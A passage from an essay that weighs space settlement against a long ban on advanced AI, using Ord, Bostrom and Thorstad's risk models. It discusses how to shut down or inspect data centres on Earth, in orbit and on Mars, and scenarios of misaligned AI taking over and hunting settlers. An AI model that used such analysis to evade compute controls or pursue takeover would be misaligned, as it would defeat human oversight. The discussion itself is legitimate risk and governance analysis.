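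### What a settlement is for during a long delay

If a ban on advanced AI held for most of a century, people would still face pandemics, wars and asteroids. A settlement protects against these much better than against a misaligned superintelligence.

Ord's estimates put the existential risk this century from everything except AI at about seven percentage points. Suppose a century-long ban leaves that risk unchanged and evenly spread, a settlement becomes self-sufficient halfway through, and it has a 70 per cent chance of surviving whatever destroys humanity on Earth. The settlement would then remove 0.07 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 2.5 points, roughly a third of the risk. Without a ban, it would remove less than 1 per cent of the risk from AI. The 70 per cent is generous, since some of Ord's seven points come from dangers nobody has identified, but even at half that figure, a settlement would protect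 against these risks far better than it does against AI.

A ban could increase some of these dangers. Pre-emptive strikes on data centres might start a war, and people would have to deal with engineered diseases without help from superintelligence. Alexander expects the risk from AI to fall during a delay while other risks rise, until waiting longer does more harm than good. He thinks that point would come after decades rather than centuries.

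Bostrom reaches a much shorter figure by asking what is best for people already alive. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, or 1,400 if superintelligence keeps their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that launching it immediately kills everyone, launching gives them longer lives on average when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. That compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom lets safety improve over time, waiting usually pays, but typically for less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. He would often develop the AI quickly and pause briefly before fully deploying it. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

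Bostrom's answer depends on counting ordinary deaths. People with 40 years left to live have very roughly a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, and waiting exposes them to that risk. Someone who cares mainly about whether humanity survives would count only the risk of extinction, which is far smaller. Bostrom leaves that case for later work, but notes that he found in a 2003 paper that even very long delays could be best from that point of view.

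He also cites a simple model by Binder that shows why. Let *b* be the yearly risk of extinction from everything except AI, and *P* the risk that superintelligence kills everyone if people launch it at time *t*. The chance of surviving both is e^(−*bt*)(1 − *P*). It is highest when 1 − *P*, the chance of a safe launch, is growing at the yearly rate *b*. Before then, delaying the launch for another year of safety work raises the overall chance of survival.

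Suppose *P* starts at 10 per cent and halves every ten years, and *b* is 0.07 per cent a year, which treats Ord's seven points as extinction risk. The best delay is then about 33 years, by which time *P* has fallen to 1 per cent. If *P* starts at 50 per cent, the best delay is about 56 years. Delays starting in 2030 would therefore end in 2063 and 2086. A self-sufficient settlement might exist by 2086, but not by 2063.

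Settlement and delay can therefore help each other. In this example, a settlement that halved *b* would make waiting safer and lengthen the best delay by about ten years, but only if it was ready in time. For someone who puts the danger from AI near 50 per cent, making the delay safer is a better reason to build on Mars than the hope of surviving a superintelligence there.

### Enforcing the limits beyond Earth

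Most plans for stopping a dangerous AI assume that people can get to the data centre. Leicht's *Escape Velocity* mentions sending in troops, pouring water on the chips and cutting the power, then suggests that by 2031 Earth may no longer be the best place to build data centres. Google and SpaceX both plan to put them in orbit. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* recounts that Google announced its project, Suncatcher, in November 2025.

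The law is less of an obstacle than JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) suggests. It argues that computing in orbit enters a legal vacuum because governments wrote the 1967 Outer Space Treaty for a different world. But under that treaty a country keeps jurisdiction over the spacecraft it registers, so the duties in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Article I* would apply to its satellites. Their enforcement clause has a clearer gap, since it describes development "anywhere on earth" as a threat, but negotiators could fix that with a few words.

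Orbital data centres would be harder to inspect because nobody can easily board thousands of satellites to check what their chips are doing. Inspectors would have to seal monitoring equipment inside before launch. Launches are impossible to hide and large satellites are easy to track, so counting orbital data centres is easier than finding chips in a basement. Governments could also shoot the satellites down, but the debris might endanger other spacecraft, including those supplying a settlement.

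Mars is a much more serious problem, because mutually assured compute destruction works only if each side can destroy the other's machines quickly. A missile would take months to reach Mars, and an AI could do a great deal in that time. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) makes the same point about galaxies, where news of an attack might take millions of years to arrive and punishment would come too late. It proposes superintelligent surveillance on every probe, but governments trying to prevent superintelligence could not use that. On Mars, they would have to rely on simpler monitors and limit what settlers could take with them.

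Limits on cargo conflict with the purpose of the settlement. To be self-sufficient, it must make its own chips, but Plan A depends on the two governments controlling every factory that makes advanced chips. The governments could let the settlers make only crude chips, good enough to run pumps and reactors but not to train AI. That might work for decades, but a population able to survive without Earth could also ignore Earth's inspectors and improve its factories.

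Politics could make inspection harder even near Earth. In November 2026 President Trump asserted America's right to develop and settle the solar system under US law (Dinner, 2026, *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation*). If American settlements follow American law, the US government could apply an AI treaty to them. But a government that wants superiority in space may not welcome Chinese inspectors at its Moon base.

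Plan A has a supplement on governing space, but accounts of it concentrate on who will own the universe after superintelligence arrives. According to *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, the supplement considers giving people claims to resources in space, perhaps with a waiting period before anyone can sell. It also suggests releasing the resources in stages, 10 per cent at first, another 10 per cent after a century and another after a millennium. It warns that if people expect bargaining power to decide the shares, they could spend the transition competing for position instead of reducing risk. Readers commenting on *AI 2040* add that the scheme forbids slavery and torture everywhere, and that Plan A expects to need superintelligence to define those terms precisely.

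The critic mainly objects to letting people sell their claims. After the Soviet Union fell, ordinary Russians received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the economy. The critic would ban sales of space resources, or leave most of them unallocated so that later generations could correct mistakes. Either rule would also affect a settlement built during the delay. If early settlers could keep whatever they occupied, governments would have a reason to rush people to Mars before the deal expired, whether or not those people could live without Earth.

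## What would end the period of high risk

Delaying AI postpones one danger, but humanity is safe only when something lowers the total risk and keeps it low. Sagan and Musk expected space settlement to provide much of that lasting reduction. Thorstad's model shows how far the risk would have to fall and how much the timing matters.

### What surviving this century is worth

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad begins with a simple model from Ord, in which every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk, *r*, that humanity goes extinct. The expected value of the whole future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. The future is worth four centuries of human life if *r* is 20 per cent, and 999 centuries if *r* is 0.1 per cent.

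Suppose people reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks unchanged. The gain is *fv*, where *v* is the value of one century, so a 10 per cent cut is worth a tenth of a century's value, however high the risk was. When the risk is higher, the same percentage cut removes more risk, but the future it protects is worth less, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly.

The time of perils hypothesis changes that result. Let the risk stay at *r* for *N* centuries, counting this one, and then fall permanently to *L*, the post-peril risk. A future that starts in safety is worth *S* = *v*(1 − *L*)/*L*. The value of cutting this century's risk by *f* is now

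*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹*S*

The part before the plus sign is the gain during the dangerous centuries, which is never more than *fv*. The rest is the gain from reaching safety, where *fr* is the amount of risk that people remove this century and (1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ is the chance of surviving the dangerous centuries that follow.

With *r* at 20 per cent, *f* at 10 per cent and *L* at 0.1 per cent, *S* is 999*v* and *fr* is 0.02. If the danger ends within one century, the gain is 0.02*v* + 0.02 × 999*v*, or about 20 centuries of human life. If it lasts five centuries, humanity has a 41 per cent chance of surviving the other four, and the gain falls to 8.3 centuries. The table gives the gain in centuries for other cases. The column for one century follows from the formula, and the other columns are Thorstad's.

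| Post-peril risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 26.9 |

Thorstad compares a short time of perils to a weekend in which you have a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. You would do a great deal to improve your odds, because a long life may follow. If the same daily risk lasted all year, you would almost certainly die whatever you did, so it would make more sense to enjoy the time you had.

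### Where settlement and AI enter

Settlement would affect the model mainly by lowering *L*, because a disaster on one world would no longer kill everyone. But to fall from 20 per cent to 0.1 per cent, risk would have to drop by 99.5 per cent. If settling Mars removed three-quarters of the risk, which is far more than the earlier estimates for AI risk suggest, *L* would be 5 per cent and *S* only 19*v*. Even if that happened within a century, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk would be worth 0.4 centuries instead of 20.

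AI affects *N*. Ordinary engineering will probably not produce a self-sufficient settlement before the twenty-second century, while most of the forecasts place transformative AI in this century. If AI goes well, it could end the danger in the first century instead of the second or third.

An extra century of danger reduces the gain by about a fifth, while a tenfold rise in post-peril risk (*L*) reduces it by nine-tenths. With two dangerous centuries, raising *L* from 0.1 to 1 per cent cuts the gain from 16 centuries to 1.6. AI therefore has to end the danger early and also leave behind the very low risk that settlement was supposed to provide.

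### Wisdom, wealth and luck

People might also become safe without AI or settlement. Sagan thought humanity had become powerful faster than it had become wise, and Ord hopes it will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad finds this too vague a reason to expect a steep fall in risk. He considers what would happen if countries that each have at least 5 per cent of the world's people acted as one. Each would then look after at most twenty times as many people as before, and so have at most twenty times as much reason to reduce existential risk. That would help, but a stronger reason to act does not cut the risk by the same factor.

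Leopold Aschenbrenner offers an economic argument, which Thorstad considers among the best. In Aschenbrenner's model, existential risk is proportional to

*C*ᵋ/*H*ᵝ

where *C* is the output of consumer goods, *H* is the output of safety measures, and the exponents ε and β say how strongly each affects the risk. As people get richer, another car or holiday matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend a growing share of their income on safety. Risk rises for a while and then falls toward zero.

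Thorstad objects that engineered diseases and rogue AI come from new technology, not from consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. A device that pushes asteroids away from Earth could also push one toward it. Ord and others therefore think research on deflecting asteroids might do more harm than good. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that societies spend the ideal amount on safety, but each country would prefer to let the others pay.

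Another argument is that the estimated risk would fall even without new technology or virtue, because nobody knows the true risk and each century humanity survives is evidence that it was lower than feared. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends Thorstad's model to risks that change over time. *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a comment on that work, starts by treating every possible level of risk as equally likely. The chance of extinction is then 1/2 in the first century, 1/3 in the second if humanity survives the first, and 1/(*n* + 1) in the *n*th if it survives that long.

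A similar calculation that starts at 20 per cent gives 1/(*n* + 4), so the estimated risk would reach 0.1 per cent only after nearly a hundred thousand years. The falling estimate also wouldn't make it more valuable to cut this century's risk. If the risk is constant but unknown, the gain is *fv* at every possible level of risk, so it is still *fv* on average. The long futures are mostly in worlds where the risk was always low, so there was little to remove.

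### The argument that Thorstad leaves out

In a footnote, Thorstad also sets aside the argument that risk could fall steeply because AI ends the danger, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the risks. He says the questions this raises are too difficult to settle in a paper.

The omission matters because AI is also Thorstad's best example of a danger that settlement would not stop. If an AI could be powerful enough to hunt down people on other planets, an aligned AI of the same power might end the period of high risk, since it could presumably detect new diseases, enforce treaties and stop anyone from building a misaligned rival. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, writes that leaving out AI puts "a big asterisk" on Thorstad's argument.

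The danger from AI may also be unusually brief. If the first superintelligence does not destroy humanity, a later one would have to overcome the first to do so, and the first would have a head start. Surviving one engineered disease gives no such protection against the next.

This reply shows only that a powerful AI *could* make people safe. The AI would also have to stay aligned for thousands of centuries, through every successor it built, and somebody would have to decide what it enforced. An AI that reliably obeyed a dictator could end wars and pandemics and still cause an existential catastrophe.

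Shulman's list of reasons why risk may fall, which Pablo quotes, is broader. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Wealth and technology protect people from all natural disasters.
2. Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation stop biological threats.
3. Advanced technology lets countries outside a nuclear war live through the nuclear winter.
4. Cheap local production shortens supply chains, so that they can regrow after a disruption.
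5. Colonies in space survive local disasters.
6. Aligned AI blocks misaligned AI and many other threats.
7. Advanced technology keeps policies stable, for example through AI police that enforce weapons treaties for billions of years.

Only the last two mention AI, so the danger could in principle end without it. But most of the first five have no date either, and an AI that did a century of research in a decade would bring them all sooner. The fourth is close to what a settlement needs for industrial closure. If engineers learned to fit a chip factory and a drug factory into a small town, a town on Earth could use them after a disaster as well as one on Mars could. Work on settlement would then be useful even if nobody ever moved to Mars.

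In a later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the leading defences of the claim that AI agents will tend to seek power are too weak to show that these agents will disempower humanity. If he is right, *r* may be much lower than 20 per cent, and a larger share of the remaining risk would come from dangers that distance does protect against. Settlement would then be a better hedge, but there would be less risk for it to remove.

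### Whether a small chance is enough

Several writers have replied that the time of perils hypothesis doesn't have to be likely for preventing a catastrophe to be very valuable. Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, argues that even a 1 per cent chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high. The pseudonymous Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, supposes there is a 10 per cent chance that near-zero risk is possible, and a 10 per cent chance that nothing else kills humanity first. Together these divide the expected value of preventing a catastrophe by a hundred, which hardly matters if the future could hold 10⁵² people.

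Thorstad's formula shows that nearly all the value in this reply comes from the most extreme versions of the hypothesis, in which risk becomes tiny after the dangerous period. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century, with a 1 per cent chance that it then falls to 0.1 per cent per century and a 99 per cent chance that it stays at 20 per cent forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 0.3 centuries, which is three times as much as without the hypothesis but not astronomical. If the later risk is one in a million instead, the same 1 per cent chance makes the cut worth about 200 centuries.

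Those are the versions Thorstad finds least credible. In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), he lists what they claim:

- Existential risk is now extremely high, perhaps 10 to 20 per cent this century.
- It will fall quickly within a few centuries.
- It will fall by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000.
- It will then stay low, without exception, for perhaps a million or a billion years.

All four have to be true together, and Thorstad does not think 1 per cent is an obvious starting point. He invents a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and has to listen to endless Christmas carols, and says he might give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Anyone can name a future with enormous stakes, so naming one is not evidence that it will happen. He also warns that each appeal to a small probability reduces the hypothesis's advantage, so that while dividing it by a hundred once may be harmless,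 a dozen such appeals would divide it by 10²⁴.

In a comment on that post, Chappell replies that Thorstad treats his own starting assumptions as neutral. Chappell finds Shulman's reasons fairly plausible and cannot see how anyone could be sure that people won't reach other stars within two thousand years. He notes that we insure our homes against fire without expecting them to burn down.

Chappell is right that a steep fall in risk deserves more credence than the carols do, because Shulman gives a mechanism for it. But this does little to support settlement. Bentham's Bulldog relies on very advanced AI to remove the risk of extinction, and the commenter mhendric points out that the argument then works only if the dangerous technology also removes the other dangers. Another commenter, Arepo, thinks the better argument is that a civilisation spread over many star systems would be almost impossible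 to destroy.

Mathers (2025) raised the problem on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*. In a comment there, Mathers gave at least a 25 per cent chance that the risk would drop below one in 100,000 per century once about 60 expanding colonies existed around other stars. But Mathers doubted that people would ever build them, because they might bring little material gain to anyone on Earth. Arepo and Mathers are both describing interstellar settlement, a far larger project than a city on Mars.

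### Models with a multiplanetary stage

Arepo has also built two calculators that treat settling other planets as one stage on the way to safety. *Two tools for rethinking existential risk* describes the model behind them, in which civilisation moves between stages such as industrial, time of perils and multiplanetary, and a catastrophe can send it back to an earlier one. A multiplanetary civilisation has at least two self-sustaining settlements. Users enter the probability of each move, and the calculators work out the chance that people eventually spread to other stars, which the model treats as lasting safety.

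| Source of the inputs | Chance of success from today | Chance from the multiplanetary stage |
|---|---|---|
| Arepo, simple calculator | 52% | 78% |
| Arepo, full calculator, pessimistic | 38% | 57% |
| Arepo, full calculator, optimistic | 70% | 72% |
| David Denkenberger, full calculator | 62% | 73% |

Denkenberger is a co-founder of ALLFED, an organisation that studies how to feed people after a global disaster. Reaching the multiplanetary stage is worth half as much as preventing extinction in the pessimistic case, where people find it hard to recover from a collapse, and only 3 per cent as much in the optimistic case. Arepo says the inputs are guesses and warns against taking any single result too seriously.

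The gap between the two columns also overstates how much the settlements themselves improve the chance of success, because a civilisation at the multiplanetary stage has already survived the risks that came before it. Suppose catastrophes ended civilisation in one possible future in three before anyone finished a settlement, and all the other futures built one, but it gave no protection. The chance of success would still be 78 per cent from the multiplanetary stage and 52 per cent from today, as in the simple calculator. The calculators have no separate stage for the arrival of AI, so they cannot show how much of the gap comes from having survived it.

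### Four outcomes of the transition

One way to test whether everything depends on AI is to consider four possible outcomes. In the first, AI is aligned and people use it well. The period of high risk then ends without settlement, though settlement can still reduce the risk that remains. Suppose aligned AI leaves an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent per century and settlement halves it. The expected future doubles from about 1,000 centuries to 2,000. But there is little reason to rush, because building the settlements a century later adds only a 0.05 per cent risk of extinction, or one chance in 2,000.

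Even then, adding settlements might not always increase safety. JordanStone argued in a comment on Rendall's post that some inventions, such as self-replicating machines that consume planets, might threaten every colony at once. If each colony had a one in 100,000 chance per century of creating such an invention, the chance that at least one of 60 colonies would do so in a century would be about 0.06 per cent, while a million colonies would almost certainly produce one. Rendall replied that defence may have the advantage over interstellar distances. One of JordanStone's proposed solutions was to have AI systems watch every colony, which would make interstellar safety depend on aligned AI too.

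A takeover by misaligned AI would also end the uncertainty, but badly. Distance gives settlers little protection, and even those who survived would remain in danger. If their risk of extinction were 10 per cent per century, they could expect to last about nine more centuries. A settlement might therefore save the species for a while without ending the time of perils.

The transition could also leave many governments, companies and AI systems in competition, with none able to keep the peace. Shulman expects the world to keep shifting until it reaches a stable state, and this could take a long time. A settlement could still be a hedge during that time. If the instability lasts five centuries, with a 10 per cent risk of extinction in each, humanity has a 59 per cent chance of surviving. If a settlement is ready after the first century and removes a third of the risk from then on, the chance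 rises to 68 per cent. The benefit is large, but the settlement may also become another rival, and the danger still ends only when the rivals reach a lasting agreement or one of them wins.

Settlement matters most if transformative AI never arrives, whether because it proves impossible or because a ban holds forever. Ord estimates the risk from everything except AI at about 7 per cent per century. If a settlement has the same generous 70 per cent chance as before of surviving whatever destroys humanity on Earth, the risk falls to 2.1 per cent per century. With a settlement in place from the start, humanity's chance of lasting another 2,000 years, perhaps long enough to reach other stars, rises from 23 to 65 per cent.

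In that future, settlement would be a serious route to safety, so not everything depends on AI. But a risk of 2.1 per cent is 21 times the 0.1 per cent in Thorstad's example. People would also need most of the other protections on Shulman's list, starting with cheap ways to detect and stop new diseases, and they would have to develop them without AI's help.
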